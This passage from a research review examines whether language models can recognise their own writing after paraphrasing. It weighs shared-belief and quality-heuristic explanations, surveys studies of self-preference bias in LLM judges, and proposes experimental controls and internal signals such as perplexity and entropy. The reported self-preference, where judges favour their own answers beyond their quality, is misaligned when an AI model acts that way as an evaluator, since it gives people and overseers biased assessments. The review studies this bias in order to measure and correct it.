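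Their explanation is "shared belief". A judge can prefer an answer, or claim it as its own, because the answer sounds familiar or because the judge agrees with it. They argue that once the two answers sound alike, only agreement can influence the choice, so the judge picks the answer it believes.

But the judge could already see both options before the paraphrasing, so the shared-belief account also has to explain why removing a cue improved recognition. Style may have been distracting the judge from a more reliable cue. Suppose a judge follows its belief about the option in half the pairs and is right in 85% of them, then goes by style in the other half and is right in 55%. Its overall score is 70%. If paraphrasing removes the style cue and the judge follows its belief every time, the score rises to 85%. If style had been right 95% of the time, the score would have fallen from 90% to 85%.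 Shared belief therefore predicts a rise only if style was the less reliable cue. This would also fit the small effect of the synonyms, because the judge loses little accuracy when an unreliable cue is weakened.

Mahbub and Feng tested which influence was stronger with a swapped-reasoning experiment, in which each model wrote a reason for the option the other had chosen. The judge then saw its own option with a reason written by the competitor, and the competitor's option with a reason written by the judge.

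The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the competitor's correct option when they had written the reason for it. The weaker judges instead chose their own wrong option more often when the competitor had written the reason for it. Mahbub and Feng conclude that stronger models recognise their own writing better and favour it even when it contradicts their original choice, whereas weaker models mainly hold to what they believe.

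The quality of the reasons could produce the same split. A strong judge usually argues better than its competitors, so the swap attaches the better argument to the correct option. A weak judge usually argues worse than its competitors, so the swap gives its wrong option a better argument. Showing the same swapped pairs to judges that had written neither reason would show how persuasive each reason was in general. The judges were also asked only which answer was correct, so the experiment did not test which text they would have claimed as their own.

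### Testing the shared-belief account

The pairs were well suited to measuring harmful preference, but they made authorship easy to guess from the option each answer defended. Exactly one answer in each pair was correct, so the two answers always defended different options. A recogniser could therefore answer the reading question again and claim whichever text agreed with its new answer. Suppose it picks its earlier option 80% of the time, the competitor's option 10% of the time and one of the remaining options 10% of the time, and guesses between the two texts when neither matches. It would then identify its own answer in 85% of pairs without using any knowledge of how it writes.

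A model that recognises its answers by the option they chose does use content, since that option is part of what the text says. But it would equally classify someone else's answer as its own if that answer chose the same option, so its apparent recognition of a text would be agreement with a conclusion.

It is also uncertain whether agreement caused the rise. Mahbub and Feng reworded only one side, so the judge may have noticed the paraphrase and chosen the other reason. The judge may also have weakened the competitor's argument while rewording it, perhaps by dropping a detail from the passage, and models tend to claim the text they think is better as their own. Some loss is plausible in the harmful cases, because the judge was paraphrasing a correct argument that it had failed to make. The human and third-party checks do not settle this, because they concerned synonym replacement and other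 small edits to the judge's own answer.

Mahbub and Feng acknowledge that they did not explore having a third model rewrite both texts. If recognition stayed as high in that condition as it was under judge paraphrasing, the rise could not have come from spotting the reworded text, and content would be the likely explanation. If recognition fell to its original level or lower, the more likely cause of the rise would be that only one text had been rewritten.

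If recognition stayed high, testing a second set of pairs, in which both models chose the same option, would show what kind of content mattered. Mahbub and Feng had some of these pairs but discarded them, because they dropped every pair in which both answers were correct. The table shows what three simple recognisers would do.

| The recogniser | Judge paraphrasing | Both reworded, different options | Both reworded, same option |
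|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the option it believes | Above 50% | Above 50% | 50% |
| Avoids the reworded text | Above 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Knows its own line of reasoning | Above 50% | Above 50% | Above 50% |

All three do well under judge paraphrasing, so this condition cannot distinguish them. The other two columns together can distinguish them, provided the paraphrases keep the content and affect both answers equally.

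### Restyled and standardised code

Mahbub and Feng repeated the one-sided edit with short Python programs from MBPP+, a set of programming problems with test cases. The judges, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, each compared their own faulty solution with a working one from one of six other models. A third model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, then restyled the judge's program without changing its comments, for instance by replacing a loop with a more compact expression. Mahbub and Feng discarded the restyled programs that gave different results from the originals, about 2% of the total.

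Recognition fell in seven of the twelve comparisons, rose in two and stayed the same in three. The samples were probably very small. In one comparison, the scores of 33.33% and 55.56% match three and five correct answers out of nine. In another, recognition rose from 13.64% to 14.29%, which fits three correct answers out of 22 and then three out of 21. Only one of the twelve original scores was above 50%, so there was little successful recognition to reduce.

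The judges' choice of the better program changed more consistently, improving in eight comparisons and worsening in none. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-3.3-70B chose the working program in 22.73% of cases before the restyling and 54.55% after, although its recognition score barely changed. Against Llama-3.2 1B, its accuracy rose from 66.67% to 83.33%, while it recognised none of its own programs in either condition. Despite the small samples, these cases suggest that an edit can reduce self-preference without reducing recognition.

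Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, made the same edits to both programs and asked about authorship directly. They edited the code with a rule-based tool instead of a language model, so no paraphraser signature could appear. The tool removed comments, type annotations and docstrings (short descriptions at the top of a function), renamed local variables to a standard series, and made the layout uniform. After these edits, every core model's solutions passed and failed the same problems as before.

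The table shows how often four models picked their own solution from a pair. The last column gives the best score that a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer program, achieved on the standardised pairs.

| Recogniser | Competitor | Original code | Standardised code | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 81.9% | 45.2% | 85.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 31.5% | 35.3% | 84.0% |
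| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 50.0% | 45.3% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 30.5% | 56.5% | 85.9% |

GPT-5 appeared to recognise its own programs mostly because of their docstrings. All of its solutions had them, compared with 17% of Grok's, and choosing the program with a docstring would have scored 91.8% on the original pairs. Without docstrings, GPT-5's score did not differ reliably from chance. Claude Haiku's score remained well below 50% because it still tended to choose the longer program as its own, and that program was usually GPT-5's.

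A fairly simple trained classifier could still tell GPT-5's code from Grok's in 93.9% of the standardised pairs, and program length alone was enough in 85.2%. The code therefore contained information about authorship that GPT-5 failed to use.

This two-sided result gives no sign that models use a second, deeper kind of recognition once style is gone. It doesn't contradict the reading experiment, though, because short programs leave little room for anything like an opinion. Two programs for a simple problem often follow the same method, and 17 to 27 of the roughly 240 pairs in each comparison became identical after standardisation and had to be dropped. Code with generic variable names may also look unlike any model's work. Barkhordar and Thapa ran the original and standardised pairwise tests six months apart, so changes to the models could account for some of the difference. For the results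 that did not differ reliably from chance, the margins of error still allow effects of up to 14 points.

GPT-5 was their only flagship model among the evaluators, and newer models may make better use of the cues that remain after rewriting. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested whether models could name a text's author after Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reworded it to hide the author's style while keeping the content. Accuracy fell, but paraphrasing did not remove the risk of identification. Stories and papers were the least affected, and authors whom the models knew well remained easier to identify. Although the test did not cover self-recognition, its results suggest that frontier models can use cues that survive a paraphrase. They do not show whether models know their own typical content comparably well.

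### One style for both answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, did reword both texts in each pair, but they measured preference, not recognition. They had models answer 500 general requests from a dataset called AlpacaEval. Each judge then compared its own answers with another model's. To separate bias from quality, they subtracted the verdict of a panel of other models:

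bias score = share of pairs in which the judge prefers its own answer − share in which the panel prefers that answer.

A judge scores 10 points if it picks its own answer 60% of the time and the panel picks that answer 50% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote both models' answers in the same "attractive" or "humorous" style. It was normally part of the panel, so Chen and colleagues removed it for this test. They report these scores for two pairs of models, each with a larger and a smaller model from the same family.

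| Judge | Shared style | Score before | Score after | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 | 70% |

All four scores shrank, but none reached zero. With 500 pairs, the margin of error on a single preference rate is about 4 points, so only the fall for Llama-3.1-8B is large enough to distinguish from sampling error when each model is taken separately. Chen and colleagues suggest that content may explain the remaining preference. They do not report how much of the original phrasing survived, so leftover wording cannot be ruled out as another explanation.

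Their check that the rewrites preserved meaning was weak. They converted the original and rewritten answers of one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, into embeddings and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE. The two clouds largely overlapped, which shows that the rewrites covered similar ground as a group, but not that each rewrite kept the claims of its original. The clouds could overlap just as well if the rewrites were shuffled among the questions. A plot of one model's answers also can't show whether DeepSeek-V3 treated both models' answers equally. The humorous style is a particular risk, since adding a joke usually means adding content.

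The bias score can also change while the judge's bias stays the same. Chen and colleagues model the chance that a judge prefers its own answer as σ(*δ* + *b*), where *δ* is the difference in quality between the answers, *b* is the judge's bias, and σ is a curve that converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1. The score is the average of σ(*δ* + *b*) − σ(*δ*). With a bias of 0.5, it is 12.2 points when the answers are equally good (*δ* = 0) but only 4.3 points when the judge's is much better (*δ* = 2), because the judge would have chosen its own answer in most of those pairs anyway. Rewriting that widened the gap in quality could therefore lower the score. A single strong rewriter seems more likely to narrow the gap, which would raise the score, so this probably isn't why the scores fell. Reporting how often the panel preferred each model before and after the rewriting would help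 to check this.

### Why preference is only indirect evidence

A judge can favour its own answer without recognising it, so a fall in self-preference after rewriting does not necessarily show a fall in recognition. The judge may agree with the answer or prefer a feature that its own writing happens to have. Barkhordar and Thapa found a clear case of the latter. Claude Haiku favoured its own code over DeepSeek's by 11.8 points more than a neutral judge did. It also chose documented programs when comparing two other models' work, so much of its apparent self-preference was a preference for documentation. The preference disappeared when both programs were standardised.

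A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because the question is hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation on the same QuALITY task. For each question a judge had got wrong, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and had the judge choose again. If the judge favours its own work, it should give its own wrong answer a higher probability than it gives the substitute.

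| Judge | Average probability given to its own wrong answer | Difference from other models' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | −6.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Llama-4-Scout | 35.3% | +6.5 points |

Only Llama-4-Scout favoured its own wrong answers, and the effect was far smaller after correction. The other two models were slightly more likely to accept a wrong answer from another source than one of their own. This fits Mahbub and Feng's finding that harmful self-preference occurs only in the larger judges, but Roytburg and colleagues did not retest DeepSeek-V3 or Llama-4-Maverick as judges.

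They also examined the role of shared belief. On mathematics, programming and general-knowledge questions, they used only substitutes that had reached the same wrong final answer as the judge, so that only the reasoning differed. Three of the eleven judges still favoured their own version: Llama-3.3-70B by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9. The other eight did not. Agreement with the final answer cannot explain the three positive results. They could come from the wording of the reasoning or from its steps, and paraphrasing both texts in each same-answer pair would help to distinguish these explanations.

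A model that rarely recognises its own text can also still prefer it. In Mahbub and Feng's table, Mistral-Small-24B identified its own answer only 8.28% of the time, yet it preferred its own wrong answer in about 73% of the harmful cases. The two figures may not cover the same questions. GPT-4 may show the reverse. It was the best recogniser in the 2024 summary study by Panickssery and colleagues, but when Roytburg and colleagues retested it on the same two news datasets, it favoured its own inferior summaries less than those of other models. The retest used only 59 examples from one dataset and 104 from the other, and the other models were newer and may have written better summaries.

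Recognition may still affect preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that telling a judge who had produced something changed its score even when the material was identical. A judge that recognised its own text might well favour it, as it would if a label identified the text as its own. In a separate experiment that removed stylistic cues, self-preference was no longer significant after controls for quality and for how severely each judge marked. A change in preference alone cannot show whether a judge recognised its text. Testing this requires asking the judge about authorship separately, using the same pairs in both original and reworded form.

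## Separating recognition from judgements of quality and agreement

A recogniser can pick out its own text without any self-knowledge, even after a third model has reworded both texts, because a faithful paraphrase keeps a text's correctness, depth and opinions. A recogniser that always picks the better text will beat chance if its own answers tend to be better. One that picks the text it agrees with, as in the shared-belief account, will beat chance if its opinions are stable. Stricter paraphrasing doesn't help, because the content checks are meant to preserve these features.

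Suppose a recogniser advised a council to keep its library open and gave four reasons, while another model advised closing it and gave one. If the recogniser is shown paraphrases of both, it may rate the first as more thorough and agree with it. It would then identify that text as its own even if a different model had written it.

### Models that choose the best answer

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) adapted the security questions that companies use to check a customer's identity. The experimenters asked ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3, to write questions whose answers would help them tell their own response from another model's. All ten models then answered a sample of these questions without being told their purpose. Finally, each model had to pick its own answer from two, three or five candidates. The experimenters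 varied the order of the candidates and removed answers that named a model or its developer. Each model made more than 45,000 choices.

Some models seemed to recognise themselves. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time. But GPT-3.5 picked its own over Claude 3 Opus's only about 30% of the time, so both usually chose the Claude answer. Across the ten models, weaker models claimed the answers of stronger ones. Ranking the models by how often their answers were chosen gave roughly the same order as MMLU, a test of general knowledge, although GPT-4 was an exception. The pattern stayed much the same when Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they preferred instead of which they had written.

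They compared tests with different numbers of candidates by assuming that a model gives every answer a score and chooses the highest. Scores for other models' answers vary around 0, and scores for its own vary around *X*, all with a standard deviation of 1. With two candidates,

accuracy = Φ(*X* / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *X* is 0, accuracy is 50%. If *X* is 1, it is about 76%. They call *X* the model's capability to recognise itself, but a model that scores answers purely on quality would have a positive *X* against weak competitors and a negative one against strong competitors. Accuracy alone can't show what the scores are based on.

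Davidson and colleagues concluded that none of the models had a general or consistent ability to recognise itself. They conjecture that training on human preferences may explain this, because it rewards a model for producing the answers people like best, so that a good answer looks like one of its own. They had no objective measure of answer quality.

Quality did not fully explain the models' choices. For answers limited to 100 words, Llama 3 70B chose its own answer 67% of the time when it had no stock opening or refusal, 80% when it had a stock opening and 88% when it had a refusal. The corresponding figures for Claude 3 Opus were 62%, 82% and 75%. A paraphraser should remove an opening compliment to the user, but a faithful one would keep a refusal because it is part of the answer's meaning.

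### The quality heuristic in newer models

St. Amand and colleagues use the term "quality heuristic" for models' habit of claiming the better text as their own. They tested 21 models from seven developers, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They ran three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 24 set-ups. The models responded to 250 prompts: 50 how-to articles to summarise, 100 requests people had made to chatbots, 50 safety-related questions and 50 programming tasks.

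In the paired recognition test, the experimenters told the model that it had written one of two responses in another conversation and asked, "Which response is your original output?" In another version, they presented the responses as the model's own earlier replies and said that another model's text had replaced one of them. Both versions also had a form with a single response. For comparison, the experimenters asked which response was higher quality, or whether a single response met the model's own standards. They showed each pair in both orders and, for single responses, swapped the digits that stood for "yes" and "no".

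They estimated quality using scores from Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Arena uses the Elo scale, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes. In the standard paired test, recognition accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points added to the recogniser's Elo lead over the competitor. Recognisers came close to a perfect score against much weaker models and fell below chance against stronger ones.

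The corresponding rise for single texts was 6 points. Scoring explains part of the difference between the two rises, because half of the individual score comes from the recogniser's own texts and does not depend on the competitor. Adjusting for this doubles the single-text rise to about 12 points, so judging texts one at a time does not avoid the heuristic.

The preference questions gave similar evidence. How often models preferred their own text explained 61% to 89% of the variation between models in paired recognition accuracy, depending on the type of task. For recognition of single texts, the range was 4% to 75%. These figures compare averages, so they do not show whether models preferred and claimed the same texts. A model might prefer its own text in 70% of pairs and claim it in 70%, but not in all the same pairs.

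### What remains when quality is similar

St. Amand and colleagues used the same data to estimate how well each model would recognise its own text when the competing model had the same Elo score. In the standard paired test, the estimate was above 50% for 21 of 23 set-ups, and for 17 of those the whole margin of error was above 50%. The table shows some of the estimates.

| Recogniser | Pairs | Single texts |
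|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 75.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.2% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44.0% | 45.9% |
| Average of all 23 | 59.9% | 54.0% |

The averages suggest that models have a modest ability to recognise their own text beyond what the quality heuristic explains, though this ability varies widely between models. Claude Opus 4.1 is the most convincing case because it did well in both formats.

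St. Amand and colleagues also restricted the analysis to pairs of models within 20 Elo points of each other, where voters would favour the stronger model in at most about 53% of comparisons. In the paired test, the correlation between a model's own Elo score and its recognition accuracy fell from 0.58–0.80 to 0.03–0.27. Stronger models' advantage had therefore come largely from being compared with weaker ones. Some models still scored above chance, but few comparisons were left, and a larger share of them involved models from the same developer. The researchers treat these results as preliminary.

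An Elo score measures a model's average appeal to human voters, so two models with equal scores can differ in quality on a particular programming task. More importantly, the recogniser's ratings may differ from the voters'. If a model is trained to write the kind of answer it also rates highly, it may rate its own text higher even when people are evenly divided, and identify the text as its own for that reason. The experiment also did not control for length or correctness.

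Recognition may also affect preference. St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim text by Qwen 3.0 30B as its own. After training, it ranked the quality of Qwen's answers 1.14 positions higher than before. Training Qwen to claim another model's text had a smaller effect, of 0.33 positions. This suggests that identifying a text as its own can make a model prefer it. But the training may instead have taught the models to choose that kind of text regardless of the question, just as training GPT-3.5 to pick longer summaries changed its answers about authorship.

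### The same answer before different judges

Instead of looking for two equally good texts, an experimenter can keep one text fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this with medical answers. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question from best to worst, without seeing who had written them. The main measure was

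answer rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own judge.

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is +2. Being good does not raise an answer's bias score, because every judge sees the same text. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions.

The table compares this measure with the more common one, the share of competing answers that a judge ranks below its own.

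| Judge | Average rank of its answers, all judges | Competitors ranked below its own | Answer rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | +2.94 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 30.2% | +0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | +0.32 |

The other judges also ranked Claude Opus 5's answers near the top, and both Qwen models ranked their own weak answers higher than the other judges did. The common measure misses this, so it makes Claude look the most biased and the Qwen models look biased against their own answers. The size of the bias is still hard to compare between judges, because the figures imply that the other judges ranked Claude's answers at about 2.0 on average. Claude could therefore raise its own answers by only one position, and it raised them by almost that much.

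Ansari and colleagues call the effect "affinity" for a model's own output rather than recognition, because the judges did not know which model had written which answer. They suggest shared style or preferred kinds of evidence as possible causes. When they revealed the names for 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 positions. Knowing who wrote an answer was therefore not necessary for the bias and did not increase it. However, they never asked the judges about authorship.

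Affinity could also come from agreement. If a model recommends a drug because it ranks that drug best, it will probably favour the recommendation as a judge, while judges that rank another drug higher will not. Keeping the text fixed doesn't remove this difference between judges. It also doesn't show which judge is right, and Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review.

### Controls to combine with rewriting

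Each control below removes a different explanation for success on reworded pairs.

| Control | Explanation it rules out | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Match pairs on correctness | The recogniser claims the correct answer | Works only for questions with checkable answers |
| Match pairs on outside quality ratings | The recogniser claims the text that others also find better | Several ratings per text, and the loss of many pairs |
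| Use pairs with the same conclusion | The recogniser claims the conclusion it believes | Labelling the conclusions, and few usable pairs on open questions |
| Also ask which text is better | The recogniser claims the text it prefers | At least twice as many judgements |
| Ask other models the authorship question | Most models would pick the same text | A full set of judgements for each added model |

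#### Matching on correctness

Correctness is the easiest aspect of quality to match. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of stronger models' self-preference was deserved, because their answers were better. In a recognition test, the experimenter can keep only pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong.

Matching on correctness may exclude few pairs. In the code study by Barkhordar and Thapa, both programs passed the tests or both failed in 228 of the 254 pairs by Claude Haiku and DeepSeek. The two judges' combined preference for their own code was 11.4 points on these pairs and 11.0 on all 254, so correctness did not explain it. Equally correct answers can still differ in ways that affect a judge's choice, as Claude Haiku's preference for documented code shows.

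Wrong answers are harder to match for quality, since one may be nearly right and the other nonsense. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their method, which compared a judge's wrong answers with other models' wrong answers. They found that only 10.4% of the self-preference measured over 37,448 evaluation pairs exceeded the level for the other models' answers.

#### Matching on outside ratings

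Essays and advice have no answer key, so the experimenter needs ratings from people or from models outside the test, such as the panel that Chen and colleagues used. The raters should see the reworded texts, because rewording can change how good a text seems.

In this invented example, a third model rewords 200 pairs of texts, and outside raters compare the quality of the texts in each pair. Recogniser A labels the better text as its own 80% of the time and chooses at random when the two are equally good. Recogniser B has some ability to identify its own content and is unaffected by quality.

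| Outside rating | Pairs | A claims its own text | B claims its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's text is better | 120 | 96 (80%) | 75 (62.5%) |
| Equally good | 40 | 20 (50%) | 25 (62.5%) |
| Competitor's text is better | 40 | 8 (20%) | 24 (60%) |
| All pairs | 200 | 124 (62%) | 124 (62%) |

Recognisers A and B both score 62% overall, well above chance. When the two texts in a pair are equally good, A falls to chance while B stays above it. But with only 40 such pairs, the margin of error is about 15 points, which is too wide to tell A from B. Reducing it to 7 points would take about 200 equally good pairs, or 1,000 pairs in total if one in five qualifies.

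The unequal pairs can help if the quality gaps are about the same size in both directions. Weighting the top and third rows equally gives (80 + 20) / 2 = 50% for A and (62.5 + 60) / 2 = 61% for B. The margins of error are then about 7 and 9 points, so B's score is distinguishable from chance without more pairs.

Unreliable ratings weaken this control. If the recogniser's texts are usually better, they will still be slightly better in many of the pairs that raters call equal, and A will still score above 50%. Averaging several raters reduces the error. The recogniser's own raw scores are not a substitute. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports that, in uncorrected scores, Kimi K2.6 rated its own material 1.09 points higher than other material on average, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated its own 0.90 points lower.

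#### Matching on agreement

If both library answers recommend keeping the building open, the recogniser can't identify its own by choosing the recommendation it agrees with. Raters should label the conclusions before the recognition test, without knowing who wrote the texts. On open questions, they may also need to record how strongly each text supports its conclusion, since "keep it open for now" and "never close it" only partly agree.

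Two texts can give different reasons for the same conclusion, and the recogniser may agree with one set of reasons more than the other. To check for agreement more directly, the experimenter can have the recogniser answer the original question again in a new conversation, then use only the pairs in which the new answer matches the competitor's conclusion and not the recogniser's earlier one. On these pairs, a recogniser that chooses the text whose conclusion it now agrees with will score below 50%, whereas one that recognises its own reasoning can still score above 50%. Such pairs will be rare and will mostly concern questions on which the recogniser is unsure, so they are better as an additional check than as the main test.

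#### Asking which text is better

Outside ratings don't measure the tested model's preferences, so the experimenter should also ask the model which of the two reworded texts is better. The experimenter should ask this in a separate conversation from the recognition question, because a model that has just called a text better may, to stay consistent, also say it wrote that text.

The answers are most useful when analysed pair by pair. Suppose the recogniser correctly identifies its own text in 85% of the pairs where it prefers that text, and in 35% of the pairs where it prefers the competitor's. Weighting the two groups equally gives (85 + 35) / 2 = 60%. If it had picked whichever text it preferred, with some random error, the figures might be 85% and 15%, which average 50%. The 10 extra points suggest that it used something besides its stated preference.

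A single preference answer is a noisy measure, so some pairs will end up in the wrong group, and the 60% may still partly reflect the quality heuristic. Repeating the preference question reduces this error. Separating the pairs by preference also hides some of the recognition the test is meant to find if the recogniser prefers a text because it has recognised it.

#### Asking other models

Experimenters can test whether a cue is specific to the recogniser by showing other models the same pairs and asking them the same question, "Which did you write?", although they wrote neither text. If the recogniser picks its own text in 62% of pairs and the other models pick that text in 61%, the recogniser's knowledge of itself can explain at most one percentage point of its score. In the example above, the other models would also reach 62% if they claimed the better text as often as recogniser A does.

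Barkhordar and Thapa's results come close to such a comparison. Claude Haiku picked its own code over DeepSeek's in 83.9% of pairs. When asked which program Claude Haiku had written, Grok-Code-Fast-1 was right in 81.6% of pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 77.3%. Claude Haiku therefore had little or no advantage over models that had written neither program. Always choosing the longer program would have been right in 89.0% of pairs.

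Asking outside models which text a named author wrote avoids falsely suggesting that they wrote one themselves, but their beliefs about that author can affect their answers. GPT-5.3-Codex identified Claude Opus 4.6's code in only 7.8% of pairs that set it against code by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It evidently could tell the two styles apart but misattributed them, perhaps because it expected Claude models to document their code. Compared with such a low baseline, almost any model would appear to recognise its own code. Asking outside models both which text they wrote and which the named author wrote shows how much the result depends on the wording.

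Research on introspection, meaning a model's access to facts about itself that others lack, uses a similar baseline. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour and trained other models to predict the same behaviour. The models predicted their own behaviour more accurately than the other models did. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models could tell if a text was generated at a high or low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The models did no better than chance and had no advantage over other models.

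A model may recognise its own text better than other models do without having any stored knowledge of its habits. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection to such comparisons, which is that models predict similar models better and every model is most similar to itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that a model may work out what it would answer and infer the result from that. A recogniser could likewise compose its own answer to the prompt and claim the candidate that resembles it most. This would be a real ability to find its own text after paraphrasing.

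The choice of outside models therefore affects the result. Unrelated models show which texts models tend to claim as their own. A close relative of the recogniser shows how much similarity alone can explain, but it may pick the recogniser's text because it writes the same way. Subtracting its score would then hide some of the recogniser's ability. Reporting the two comparisons separately is better than averaging them. With 200 pairs, each shown in both orders, every outside model adds 400 judgements.

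## Signals inside the model that paraphrasing may or may not remove

Recognition scores measure whether a model still identifies its own text after rewriting, but not which signals it uses. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also record its token probabilities and its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. The model could use at least four signals to recognise its text: how probable it finds each word, features it has learnt to associate with its own style, how closely the text matches what it would have written, and the conversational role in which the text appears. The table lists the predicted effect of two-sided rewriting on each signal.

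| Signal | A third model rewords both texts | The recogniser rewords both texts |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The gap between the texts shrinks | The gap shrinks, because both texts become predictable |
| Learned features of its own style | They weaken, unless the third model writes like the recogniser | They appear in both texts |
| Match with what it would have said | The match in content stays, the match in wording weakens | The match in content stays, and both texts match in wording |
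| Conversational role | No change | No change |

Researchers have tested few of these predictions directly, and most of the evidence below comes from experiments on unaltered text.

### Token probability

As a language model reads, it gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity summarises how well it predicted the tokens that actually came. For a text of *T* tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(token | all earlier tokens)],

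where the sum runs over the whole text. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The perplexity is 2.8, as if the model had been choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step. If a paraphraser replaces the last token with a synonym that the model gave a probability of 0.01, the perplexity rises to 6.3.

A model usually assigns higher probability to its own text than to text from other sources, so low perplexity could help it recognise its own writing. Rewording by a third model should remove much of this advantage, but perhaps not all. The model may also assign higher probability to its usual arguments than to unfamiliar ones, however they are worded.

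The nearest test comes from detectors that separate human from machine text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) made five paraphrases of each of 100 human and 100 machine documents and scored the paraphrases instead of the originals. It measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A detector based on the text's log-likelihood, which is closely related to perplexity, fell from 0.86 to 0.63, keeping 36% of its above-chance score. Fast-DetectGPT, which also uses token probabilities, fell from 0.95 to 0.81, keeping 69%. That remaining 0.81 is too high to support the paper's conclusion that a paraphrase reflects the paraphraser and not the input.

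Paraphrasing that removes the difference in perplexity may not change a recogniser's answers, because the recogniser may not have been using perplexity. Ackerman and Panickssery tested whether Llama3-8b-Instruct used it, after equalising the lengths of the texts. The table covers pairs of the model's own text and human text. If the model tended to identify lower-perplexity texts as its own, the correlation in the last column would be clearly negative.

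| Texts | Pairs in which its own text had lower perplexity | Correlation between relative perplexity and authorship answer |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 80% | 0.04 |
| XSUM summaries | 54% | −0.01 |
| Wikipedia tasks | 64% | 0.06 |
| Continuations | 99% | −0.04 |

Always picking the text with lower perplexity would have been almost perfect on the continuations, but the model's answers were practically unrelated to perplexity. In comparisons with text from other models, the correlations between the two were no higher than 0.16 and usually had the wrong sign. This result comes from one small model from 2024, but it shows that a model can compute a useful signal without using it to answer a question about authorship.

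Perplexity may have more influence on which answer a judge prefers. A check in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests it isn't the whole explanation there either. Judges still favoured their own programs among the quarter of outputs they found most predictable, with a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no bias. On health questions, the ratio was only 1.03.

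### Uncertainty about the next token

Output entropy is related to perplexity, but it measures how uncertain a model is before it sees the next token:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

summed over all possible next tokens. If two words are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.06.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models from different developers answer 20 simple questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model then read all five sets of answers and had its lowest average entropy on its own. One model writing more predictable text than the others cannot explain this result, because it held for all five.

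The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference, so the effect seems to come from the training that turns a base model into a chat model. The effect also grew with model size, from practically none at about 2 billion parameters to an advantage of 0.1 to 0.4 nats on the models' own text at about 70 billion.

Part of the explanation is surprise, which is −log *p* for a token of probability *p*, so less probable tokens are more surprising. When Asvin G. and Lindsey added a more surprising token to a text, the entropy of the model's next-token predictions rose. They also found activations that track surprise, and changing these activations changed the entropy. A paraphraser's unexpected synonyms should therefore raise the entropy on a model's own text and narrow the entropy gap between that text and other text.

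Some of the advantage might survive paraphrasing, however, because entropy also depends on the topic. In another experiment, the researchers prefilled the model's reply with the opening words "Haggis is" after a request either to describe haggis or to think of any food. The chat model was less certain about the rest of its answer in the second case, and the same happened in all eight subject areas tested. The opening words were identical, so their style can't account for the difference. The researchers suggest that the model had already settled on another food. A faithful paraphrase would keep the topic and so leave this part of the signal in place. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test paraphrased text, so both effects of rewriting on entropy are predictions.

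### Learned features of the model's own style

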